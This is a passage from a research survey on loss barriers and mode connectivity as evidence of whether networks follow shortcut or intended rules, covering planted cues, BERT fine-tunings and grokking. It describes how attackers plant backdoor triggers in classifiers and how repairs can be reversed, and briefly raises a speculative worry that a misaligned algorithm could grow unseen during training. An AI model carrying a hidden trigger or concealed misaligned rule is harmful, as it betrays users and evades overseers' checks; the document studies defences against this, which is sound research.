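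That second finding needs a control, because Sonthalia and colleagues found barriers even between matched networks that had learned from the same data in the same way. Lubana and colleagues ran such a control on networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. They used artificial data with two features that each predicted the label perfectly, one readable with a single threshold and the other only with several. Networks that used the same feature were linearly connected, although those using the harder feature had to be matched first. Networks that used different features had a barrier even after matching. This is good evidence that using different features can cause a barrier, but it doesn't show how much of the barrier between the deep networks comes from the cue.

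Behaviour on the altered test images changed along every path, including the curves. Some change was inevitable, because the model at one end fails when the cue is randomised and the model at the other end doesn't. For the same reason, no path between them could meet Lubana and colleagues' definition of "mechanistic connectivity", which requires low loss along the path on every altered dataset. More usefully, the experiments found that the loss on the data used to find a curve does not show where the rule changes.

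### Fine-tuning on clean images

Lubana and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by fine-tuning cue-trained networks for another 100 passes on images without cues. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned networks still followed the cue. Each was linearly connected to its original network on cued data, and the two behaved alike on the altered test images.

A large learning rate produced both a barrier and a network that ignored the cue. A barrier also appeared even at a small learning rate if every image in the original training set carried the cue. Those networks had learned nothing useful about the photographs, so fine-tuning had to teach them a new rule.

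A larger learning rate moves the weights further, which can raise the barrier by itself. The learning rate could therefore affect the barrier and the behaviour separately, so the shortcut's survival may not be due to fine-tuning failing to cross a barrier.

An even simpler explanation may be that clean images can teach the network the intended rule without removing the shortcut. In the two-weight model, removing the cue means setting x₂ to 0, so the loss becomes (w₁ − 1)². Starting from the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), gradient descent moves w₁ to 1 but leaves w₂ at 0.5, because the loss doesn't depend on w₂. If x₂ is present but random, the loss is (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², and gradient descent removes the shortcut by moving w₂ to 0.

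### What a barrier implies

Based on these experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two solutions cannot be linearly connected, even after accounting for the architecture's symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls this a conjecture.

The conjecture is equivalent to its contrapositive, that mechanistically similar solutions can always be linearly connected once we allow for symmetries. The converse, that mechanistically dissimilar solutions always have a barrier between them, is false. Lubana and colleagues give a counterexample. If a model's output is linear in its weights, the average of two exact solutions is another exact solution, whatever rules the two follow. The two-weight model is an example of such a model.

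So even if the conjecture is true, we can't tell whether a suspect model and a trusted one follow the same rule by finding no barrier between them. Connected networks did behave alike in the fine-tuning experiments, but that is an observation about those networks and doesn't follow from the conjecture.

Lubana and colleagues prove a restricted version of the converse. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, fixed and equal outgoing weights, and an exact fit to the data. Along the straight path between two such networks, each neuron's response to a given input is either linear or has one upward bend, where the neuron switches on or off. Upward bends can't cancel in a sum with positive weights, so the output can stay constant only if no neuron switches. The same neurons must therefore be active at both ends. They then argue that networks relying on features of different complexity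 must have different neurons active, however we reorder the neurons, so the networks can't be linearly connected.

They offer a looser argument for the conjecture itself, that if two networks have nearly the same fraction of active neurons, some reordering of the neurons should make them linearly connected. A matching fraction is not enough, because the two-neuron networks for |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂| both have exactly one neuron active for each of the four training inputs, yet no low-loss path joins them.

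The conjecture is also hard to refute by experiment. A defender could respond to the barriers that Sonthalia and colleagues measured by saying that the algorithm missed a better matching, or that the networks differ under some intervention nobody tried. Both replies are reasonable, so a measured barrier can't on its own establish that two networks follow different rules.

### Creating a barrier on purpose

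Lubana and colleagues put the conjecture to use in a method called connectivity-based fine-tuning. It starts from a cue-trained network and tries to move it to a place with a barrier between it and its starting point. In the main experiments, the network had learned from 47,500 images, of which 60% to 90% had the cue, and another 2,500 clean images were available for the repair. The training loss is

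clean loss + barrier term + (1/K) × invariance term,

where K is the number of classes.

- **Clean loss.** This is the ordinary classification loss on the clean images, and it teaches the network to recognise the objects.
- **Barrier term.** At each step, the method picks a random point on the straight line between the current weights and the original ones, measures the loss there on images with the cue, and penalises its distance from 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 37%. Without such a target, training could push the loss up indefinitely.
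- **Invariance term.** For each class, the method averages the activations just before the last layer, once over images with the cue and once over clean images. It penalises the squared distance between the two averages.

The table gives accuracy for networks whose original training data had the cue in 60% of images. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the medium learning rate, 0.01, which is also the starting rate for the connectivity-based method. Last-layer retraining replaces only the final layer. A good repair should give similar accuracy in the first three columns and chance accuracy in the last (10% for CIFAR-10 and Dominoes, 1% for CIFAR-100).

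| Dataset | Method | Cue absent | Cue present | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.4% | 99.2% | 12.8% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Last-layer retraining | 35.5% | 99.2% | 12.1% | 89.0% |
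| CIFAR-100 | Connectivity-based | 42.7% | 65.0% | 36.4% | 14.6% |
| Dominoes | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.4% | 96.8% | 43.8% | 56.1% |
| Dominoes | Last-layer retraining | 74.6% | 94.4% | 39.8% | 53.0% |
| Dominoes | Connectivity-based | 72.0% | 64.9% | 67.5% | 9.9% |

On CIFAR-10 the method almost eliminates reliance on the box. It also keeps much of what the network learned in its original training, since a new network trained on only the 2,500 clean images reaches 47.5% accuracy. The method works less well on CIFAR-100, where adding the cue still raises accuracy from 42.7% to 65.0%, so the repaired network still uses it. When the cue was in 90% of the original training images, the repaired CIFAR-100 network picked the class the cue indicated for 46.0% of the test images with randomised photographs.

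How much of this is due to the barrier? Lubana and colleagues removed each term in turn. With the cue in 60% of the original training images, accuracy on images with a randomised cue was as follows:

| Dataset | Full method | Without barrier term | Without invariance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.4% | 69.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.4% | 17.5% | 36.5% |
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 63.2% | 41.8% |

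The barrier term matters most on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the method does well without it, probably because the invariance term compares images that have the cue with images that don't. Ordinary fine-tuning and last-layer retraining used only the clean images, so they had less information.

Training with the barrier term alone can also produce the wrong new rule. On Dominoes with the cue in 80% of the original training images, the version without the invariance term reached 71.3% accuracy when the cue was absent but only 20.1% when a correct cue was present, because the network had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. In principle, a network could also satisfy the barrier term by reordering its neurons and keeping the old rule, since the method does no neuron matching, but small gradient steps are unlikely to find such a reordering.

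The method also requires images known to lack the shortcut. Experimenters who added the box themselves can easily get such images, but a developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is would struggle to collect them.

### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining did poorly in these comparisons, but it has worked well elsewhere. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, freeze a trained network, discard its last layer and train a new one on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

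One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training set, 240 of 4,795 images have a mismatched background. A standard network classified 74.9% of images correctly in its worst combination of bird and background, and retraining the last layer raised this to 92.9%. The same retraining raised accuracy in the worst group from 46.9% to 88.3% when the task was to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men make up 1% of the training images.

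The network had evidently learned to recognise birds before the repair, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Even a version trained with no mismatched backgrounds reached 94% accuracy in its worst group when the test images had plain grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on ordinary test images.

This is a more realistic counterexample to the claim that different rules always have a barrier between them. The networks before and after the repair differ only in the last layer. Along the straight line between them, the class scores change linearly, and the cross-entropy loss is convex in those scores. The loss therefore can't rise above the corresponding mixture of the losses at the two ends, on any set of images. Reliance on the background can drop sharply without any barrier. (If the repaired network still uses the background slightly, the yes-or-no definition would call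 the two networks similar, which is another reason to measure the degree of reliance.)

The method most likely failed on the box cues because of the retraining data. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the backgrounds but balanced them, so that a network relying on the background would make mistakes. Lubana and colleagues used images with no box, which is like setting x₂ to 0 instead of randomising it. If no boxes appear, a neuron that responds to both the shape of an aeroplane and the aeroplane box looks like a good aeroplane detector.

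Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) independently support this explanation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Earlier work had found that the method helped even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. They first tested a geometric explanation that starts with neural collapse, in which the activations for all training images of a class shrink towards one average, but they didn't see this happen within the usual training time. They then varied the balance of the new data on four standard benchmarks. Retraining gave no improvement when the balance was the same as in training, and a large improvement when it was better. Two versions of the method that seemed to work without balanced groups turned out to balance them implicitly.

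The method also works only if the network has already learned the intended features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls this kind of assumption tenuous. When a simple digit predicted the label perfectly and the intended feature was the difference between a car and a truck, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the intended feature well from the network's activations.

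### Repairing tampered classifiers along a path

A backdoor is a shortcut planted by an attacker, who adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and labels them with a chosen class. The network then works normally unless an image contains the trigger. Removing a backdoor is much the same problem as the one Lubana and colleagues face, except that the defender usually doesn't know the trigger.

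Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a low-loss curve between two backdoored networks, using a small set of clean images. The networks at both ends of the curve had the backdoor, but most of those between them did not. On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images, a network one tenth of the way along the curve had 88% accuracy on clean images, and the trigger worked in 1.1% of cases, compared with nearly 100% at the ends. With 50 clean images, accuracy was 63% and the trigger worked in 2.5% of cases.

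Ordinary fine-tuning also removed this backdoor on CIFAR-10, but with 50 images it left only 46% accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, both methods reached 89% accuracy with 250 clean images. However, the trigger still worked in 63% of cases after fine-tuning, compared with 4.3% for the curve. The CIFAR-10 result shows that training on images without a shortcut can remove it. Real networks use the same weights for many features, so learning from clean images can also damage a trigger detector.

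Random changes to the weights were much less useful for removing the backdoor. They cut the clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks to between 21% and 24%, while the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time. In the surrounding neighbourhood of weight space, the backdoor therefore withstood random changes better than the network's ordinary abilities did. Some directions remove the backdoor without much other damage, but a random search is unlikely to find them.

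If there is only one tampered network, Zhao, Chen and colleagues fine-tune a copy of it and use that as the other end of the curve. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, found that this can fail when the original and the copy are in the same low-loss basin, because the backdoor survives along the whole curve. They instead reorder the copy's neurons to make its activations at each position as different as possible from the original's. The copy still has the backdoor but is far from the original in weight space. They train a curve between the two networks on clean images and take a network from the middle, where the trigger has largely stopped working. They then match this network's neurons with the original's and train a second curve between the two, which restores some of the lost accuracy.

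The networks at the two ends of the first curve follow the same rule, so the repair can't come from moving towards a network with a better rule. It seems to come from leaving the original basin and then rebuilding the network with only clean data. Peng and colleagues report that the method performs about as well as the best existing defences. Weight-space distance is therefore useful for repair even when it doesn't indicate which rule a network follows.

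### How far a repair goes

A repaired network can look safe and still be close to its old behaviour. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied several standard repairs to backdoored networks, then briefly retrained them on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger. The backdoor returned after five passes through the images. For two of the best defences, the share of triggered images that fooled the network rose by about 82 and 85 percentage points on average. Networks that had never had the backdoor did not acquire it from the same retraining.

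One repair that did last was to train the network on triggered images with their correct labels, which assumes that the defender knows the trigger. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the trigger worked in 1.3% of cases after this repair and in 2.2% after the attempt to restore the shortcut. This fits the evidence from last-layer retraining, because training on these images directly penalised the shortcut.

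Min and colleagues compared the repairs by mixing each repaired network's weights with those of the tampered network, moving along the straight line between them. With the usual repairs, the trigger worked again in more than 20% of cases once the tampered network made up more than half of the mixture. With the lasting repair, the trigger stayed ineffective until the tampered network made up over 80%. They describe the tampered and repaired networks as lying in separate basins, judged by how often the trigger fails. This is not a barrier in the usual sense, because the trigger works at one end of the line and fails at the other, so its success rate has to change somewhere between them. The position of that change is more informative, because it measures how far the repaired weights can move back toward the tampered ones before the trigger starts working again.

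They used this to design a repair that doesn't require the real trigger. An existing algorithm first estimates what the trigger looks like. At each training step, the method temporarily moves the weights towards the tampered network, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the weights as they were before the move. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, the trigger worked in 2.2% of cases after the repair and 4.6% after the attempt to restore its effect. The repair lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points.

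In another experiment, Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained a curve between an ordinary classifier and one trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The ordinary loss had no barrier along the curve, but the loss on adversarial examples did. Even when the curve joined two resistant networks, the networks along it were less resistant than those at its ends. They could find a resistant path by training the curve on adversarial examples. Whether two desirable networks are connected can therefore depend on which loss is measured and what the path was trained to preserve.

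### Natural shortcuts

Lubana and colleagues used only artificial cues and small networks in their experiments. Changing only the grass behind a cow in a natural image is much harder than moving an artificial box. They left natural images to future work and suggested using generative models to produce the altered versions.

Kirichenko and colleagues provide some evidence on a natural shortcut, although they measured behaviour rather than barriers. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised the rate of classification by shape to 81.4%,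 with 60.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The last layer therefore accounts for only part of the preference for texture.

Later work also suggests that natural shortcuts are spread through the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares training on skewed data with training on clean data and estimates how much each layer contributes to the loss of accuracy. Early layers contribute mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mostly by forgetting the intended features. The pattern varies with the dataset and the architecture. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy in the worst groups but left the network susceptible to shortcuts.

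A shortcut spread over many layers could still have its own direction in weight space, since one direction can involve every weight. But it would be harder to find and to change without side effects. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes this problem with backdoors, whose weights are hard to separate from those the network needs for its normal task. Researchers have also found barriers between text classifiers that learned different strategies from the same data, with no planted cue.

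## Barriers among models trained in the ordinary way

In ordinary training, nobody deliberately introduces a shortcut. The rule a model learns can depend on chance, such as the order of the training examples. To study this, researchers train many models in the same way and check whether the barriers between them divide the models into groups that follow different rules.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, gave a reason to expect only one group. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned them on new images, including clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. Along the straight line between two fine-tuned copies, test performance generally did not drop, and at some points it was slightly better than at either end. Networks trained on the new images from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when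 both started from the same weights.

Distance alone doesn't explain the contrast. On clip art, two fine-tuned copies ended 178 units apart and two networks trained from scratch ended 822 apart. On the X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, but still only the networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned copies of one model stay in the same basin, meaning a convex region where the test error stays close to its average and outside which it rises. If that held for every kind of model, a straight-line barrier could never separate two fine-tuned copies that had learned different rules.

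### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

Text classifiers were different. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer.

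All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the words match will predict that it does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some models had evidently learned a shortcut that did not show in their MNLI scores.

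Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for barriers between these 100 models. They also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to spot duplicate questions (QQP) and 48 to judge whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). For each pair of models, they measured the loss on ordinary validation data at every tenth of the straight line between them.

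They measured the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. The usual barrier is zero, because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. But the loss rises from 0.3 to 0.5 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

A clustering algorithm then used the gaps to split the models for each task into two groups. Models in the same group had little or no barrier between them, while models in different groups often had a large one. The smaller group had 12 models on MNLI and only one on CoLA. The table gives average scores, with the larger group first. Scores are F1 for QQP and the Matthews correlation for CoLA, and both equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

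| Task | Ordinary data | Diagnostic data | What the diagnostic data contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% and 83.9% | 30.1% and 9.6% | Pairs with the same words but no implication |
| QQP | 0.879 and 0.872 | 0.436 and 0.424 | Questions with their words rearranged |
| CoLA | 0.601 and 0.600 | 0.537 and 0.576 | Sentences from linguistics papers not used in training |

The clearest result is on MNLI, where word overlap nearly always led the 12 models in the smaller group to the wrong answer. The best of them scored only about 16%.

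The larger group had not learned the intended rule either. The right answer to all of these HANS pairs is "not implied", so guessing would score 50%, but the larger group averaged 30%. It also tended to make a different error, wrongly answering "implied" when the second sentence is a grammatical part of the first. For example, "If the doctor left, the lawyer stayed" does not imply "the doctor left". Models that avoided this error were mostly in the word-overlap group, probably because they had not learned enough grammar to make it. The barrier therefore separates two shortcuts, one based on words and the other on syntax, rather than a shortcut from an aligned solution.

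The barrier also appears only on straight paths. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between the two groups on which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, although the loss on the word-overlap pairs rose. As with the planted cues, the models are separated along straight lines but still connected by low-loss curved paths.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found the same split by another method. They took the ten MNLI models that did best on the word-overlap pairs and the ten that did worst, and built hybrids by joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Switching models early in the network hardly affected MNLI accuracy. When the switch came after about three quarters of the layers, accuracy fell significantly if the two models came from different groups,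 but hardly at all if they came from the same group. Each hybrid is a point in weight space well away from the straight line between the two original models, so the grouping is not limited to that line. It also seems to arise mainly in the last quarter of the network.

### How well the groups predict behaviour

Juneja and colleagues scored each model by how much closer it was to the centre of one group than to the centre of the other. On MNLI, this score had a correlation of 0.67, ignoring the sign, with accuracy on the word-overlap pairs, which means it accounts for about 45% of the variation in accuracy between models. Sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss can rise near a model, had a correlation of only 0.24. On QQP, the group score had a correlation of 0.64 with performance on the rearranged questions.

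A developer could sort models into groups using only the training data, since convexity gaps in the training loss gave a correlation of 0.70 on MNLI. Finding out which shortcut each group follows would still require a test that exposes the shortcut.

These correlations may arise because the smaller groups contain slightly worse models, which also do worse on diagnostic tests. The group scores predicted performance on ordinary data even better, with correlations of 0.74 on MNLI and 0.86 on QQP, though these two figures may be inflated because the ordinary scores and the gaps came from the same validation data. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports a similar pattern in transformers with partly or fully reset weights, where the models that could be linearly connected after matching also generalised better.

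For MNLI, the two traps provide a good answer to this objection, because a group that was simply worse should do worse on both, but each group tends to fail on a different one. The QQP results don't provide a similar answer. Every model in the smaller group was at least five standard deviations below the larger group's average on ordinary questions, but some were only 0.6 standard deviations below it on the rearranged ones. Juneja and colleagues accept that sensitivity to word order may not be the real difference between the QQP groups. On CoLA, the single outlier did better than all the others on unfamiliar sentences, but one model out of 48 is weak evidence for a pattern.

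### Fifty models with one strategy

A barrier between two models is not by itself evidence that they use different strategies. Konda's 50 transformers classified elliptic curves by rank almost identically, yet Konda found a barrier between every one of the 1,225 pairs. At the worst point on the line between two models, accuracy was typically about 44%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing between two almost equally common classes.

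The models were also similar internally. The input is a sequence of 128 numbers in which the entries at prime positions determine the rest, and all 50 models attended more to those positions. Konda could also use each model's activations to estimate a quantity closely tied to the right answer. In one representative model, several neurons computed almost exactly the Mestre-Nagao sum, a known formula for estimating rank.

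The elliptic curve models agreed on ordinary test curves, but the BERT models also looked alike on ordinary data, so a test like HANS for elliptic curves might still reveal differences. However, the internal similarities between the elliptic curve models make it much more likely that they share one strategy and encode it in different coordinates.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, measured how much of a barrier a difference in coordinates can create between small transformers that also started from separate random weights. They reordered the neurons and attention heads of one model and rotated its residual stream, choosing the changes that gave the lowest loss near the middle of the line. The table gives the loss barriers that remained.

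| Matching | Image model, CIFAR-10 | Image model, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Reordering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Differences in coordinates account for the entire barrier between the image models and about nine tenths of the barrier between the language models. Matching only the order of the neurons would have left a substantial barrier in all three cases. Li and Shen likewise found much higher barriers when they left out the symmetries of the attention layers, especially in image transformers. So researchers have to remove all the symmetries they can, including the continuous ones, before treating a barrier between separately trained transformers as evidence about strategy.

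### Why the BERT groups are harder to dismiss

Yao and colleagues note that researchers usually see linear connectivity when models share their early training or when someone has matched their neurons. Konda's models meet neither condition. The BERT models share all of their pretraining, so their neurons should still be in corresponding places. Juneja and colleagues checked this by running a matching algorithm from *Git Re-Basin* within each attention head, and the best order it found was the existing one. They did not test rotations, and they acknowledge that the algorithm may have missed a better order.

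The BERT survey also has a control that Konda's lacks, because many of its model pairs have no barrier. If differences in coordinates between random seeds caused the barriers, they should appear within the groups as well as between them. A symmetry could in principle split the models into two groups, but it would not change their behaviour, so it couldn't explain why one group makes word-overlap errors far more often. This evidence comes from the pattern of barriers across many models, which a developer with one suspect model and one trusted model would not have.

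### Does the strategy cause the barrier?

The BERT survey shows that natural shortcuts can correlate with groups in weight space, but not that learning a different strategy creates the barrier. The experimenters only observed which strategy each run learned, so something else in the run, such as an unlucky start, could have led to both the strategy and the barrier. Lubana and colleagues had more control because they chose the cue that each network learned.

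Several of Juneja and colleagues' own results suggest that barriers and strategies can come apart:

- **A better-trained model.** RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining. Its fine-tuned copies did much better on the word-overlap pairs and formed no clear groups, yet the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT models.
- **A different start.** When they trained BERT's new classification layer on its own before fine-tuning the whole network, most of the barriers and the clear groups disappeared. Scores on the word-overlap pairs shifted only slightly.
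- **Distance.** Grouping the models by the plain distance between their weights predicted the diagnostic scores almost as well on MNLI (a correlation of 0.60) and better on QQP (0.85). The barriers may partly reflect how far apart the runs ended up. They are not just a measure of distance, though, because the relation between the two was different within groups and between them.
- **Size.** Among the smallest BERT models, every kind of pair had a barrier. Among the largest, none did, even between the best and worst models on the word-overlap pairs.

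The effect of size matters most for anyone who wants to use barriers as a warning sign. If the best and worst large models still follow noticeably different rules, there is no longer a barrier on the straight line between them to show it. BERT-large has about 340 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

The groups seem stable late in training. Juneja and colleagues compared the QQP models at 15,000, 25,000 and 34,110 steps. Some models near the border drifted from the smaller group to the larger one, but models near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre, so further training on the same data would probably not have moved them out of their group.

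### Evidence from newer models

Two studies from November 2026 measure straight-line connectivity in newer language models. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a model, trained on the same task in English and in another language. For sentence inference (MNLI) and question answering, the paper finds no barrier between the two adapters when tested in the non-English language. The English adapter already works in that language, so the two seem to have learned much the same skill. For mathematics, the paper does find a barrier. These results fit the idea that adapters with shared skills have connected weights, but the adapters were trained on different data, and training on mathematics may also have moved the weights further.

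*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) covers 18 models, each trained more than once to follow a rule, with different random seeds. It measures how reliably the model follows the rule at points on the line between the weights of two such runs. At the worst point, the median pair kept 98% of the improvement from training, and the lowest figures were 90% for a cipher and 94% for a lookup rule. In another test, one copy of a model learned from example answers to respond in French, German or Spanish, and a second copy learned to imitate how the model behaves when told to use that language. Halfway between the two copies' weights, the model used the right language at least 87% of the time in all 33 pairs.

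These results, which measure how well the model follows the rule, agree with Neyshabur and colleagues' account of fine-tuned copies sharing one basin. Lubana and colleagues' conjecture also predicts them for models with the same mechanism. But the experimenters chose the behaviour in advance and trained both endpoint models to show it. Neither study fine-tunes a large generative model many times on data that permit a shortcut and then checks whether the models that took the shortcut form a separate group.

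## Following the weights during training: grokking and reward hacking

The models in the BERT survey had all finished training. Following a single network through training can show how it moves from one rule to another, and whether the loss rises on the way. Researchers have studied this most closely in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and, long afterwards, starts to get new examples right. Memorisation counts as a shortcut solution because it fails on new inputs.

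### Two solutions in one network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

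The finished network works like a clock with 113 hours. It turns the inputs a and b into angles, adds them, and gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. The frequency w sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies. Each score also comes close to its peak at some wrong answers, but all five peak together only at the correct one. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

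Knowing these frequencies, they could measure two new losses on earlier versions of the network. The restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the general algorithm would do alone. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training data, so it measures how well memorisation would do alone.

| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Ordinary test loss |
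|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Over 8,000 epochs, the network gradually relied less on memorisation and more on the general algorithm to answer the training examples, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped only when the network lost what it had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the same three phases, with some overlap, in networks that learned other mathematical operations.

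Weight decay seems to drive the change. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation. In 2023 Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between two circuits, in which weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this account correctly predicted two new effects. One was "ungrokking", where a network that has grokked fails again on new examples after further training on a smaller dataset. The other was "semi-grokking", where the delayed improvement is only partial.

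In the two-layer model with output u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, such a competition can occur without a barrier. Suppose the intended feature is now twice as large as the shortcut feature, with x₁ = 2y and x₂ = y in training. If p₁ = u₁v₁ and p₂ = u₂v₂, the model fits the data exactly whenever 2p₁ + p₂ = 1. For two weights with product p, the smallest sum of squares is 2p, reached when both weights equal √p.

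| p₁ (intended) | p₂ (shortcut) | Training loss | Smallest sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As long as u₁ and v₁ start slightly above zero, a little weight decay will steadily move the model from the shortcut to the intended rule while training loss stays near zero. If the shortcut feature were the larger one, weight decay would move the model towards the shortcut. Grokking is a favourable case because one general algorithm needs a smaller weight norm than thousands of memorised answers. With the planted box cues, the shortcut probably needs a smaller norm than the intended rule.

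Nanda and colleagues' training run followed a low-loss path from a memorising solution to a general one. In that network, the two solutions are therefore not separable, if separable means that no low-loss path connects them.

### The dispute about basins

The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* uses these results to argue that, during grokking, the weights move towards memorisation and the general algorithm at once. The gradient points mostly towards better memorisation but also slightly towards the general algorithm, and in a space with so many dimensions, one step can improve both. The visible shape of the loss mostly reflects whichever algorithm currently determines the output. This differs from a common picture of grokking, in which the weights first settle in a basin for memorisation, then drift along the bottom until they happen to reach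 a path to a separate basin for the general algorithm.

According to the post, the general algorithm begins to form at roughly the start of training. That is too early, since Nanda and colleagues found that the network did not use its final frequencies for the first 1,400 epochs. But the general algorithm still formed well before the test loss dropped, which is all the argument requires.

One commenter objected that a network can't be in two basins at once. On the commenter's definition, two points share a basin only if they implement the same algorithm, with the same intermediate steps, and the network's internal symmetries can turn one into the other. Adding or removing any piece of circuitry therefore moves the network into a different basin, so a network halfway through grokking is passing through one of dozens of basins other than the memorising and general ones.

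The two sides do not disagree about anything Nanda and colleagues measured. They would give the same account of what the network computes at each epoch and what its loss is. The definition matters for what follows from saying that two solutions are in different basins:

- If a basin is a region of low training loss, the statement is a factual claim about the landscape, and the flat training loss during grokking is evidence against it.
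- If a basin is defined by its algorithm, the statement is true of any two algorithms, but finding out which basin a network is in requires knowing its algorithm already. The basins also need not have any rise in loss between them. Every row of the table above would be in a different one.

So the word "basin" can still be used under the strict definition, but that definition gives developers no new way to detect a shortcut or keep a network away from one.

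The post's author worries that a misaligned algorithm that scores better could build up throughout training while an aligned one still produces nearly all the output. If so, making the aligned algorithm's basin very wide might not be enough to keep training there. The author calls this speculative and is unsure whether we can learn much from grokking about language models, which have far fewer weights relative to their training data. The experiment does support part of the worry. Nanda and colleagues could track the growing algorithm only because they had already worked out its final form, and they say they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen.

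### Telling the solutions apart by their surroundings

The strict definition would be more useful if we could tell its basins apart with a measurement, without working out the algorithm. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies one candidate, the local learning coefficient λ. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost equally well. Unlike ordinary curvature, λ does not depend on how the network encodes its function.

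Cullen and colleagues trained small networks with squared activations on addition modulo 53. They estimated the coefficient from the training data alone and averaged it over 100 runs. The coefficient rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed, even though training accuracy had stopped changing. They interpret this as a move from a memorising basin to a generalising basin with a lower coefficient.

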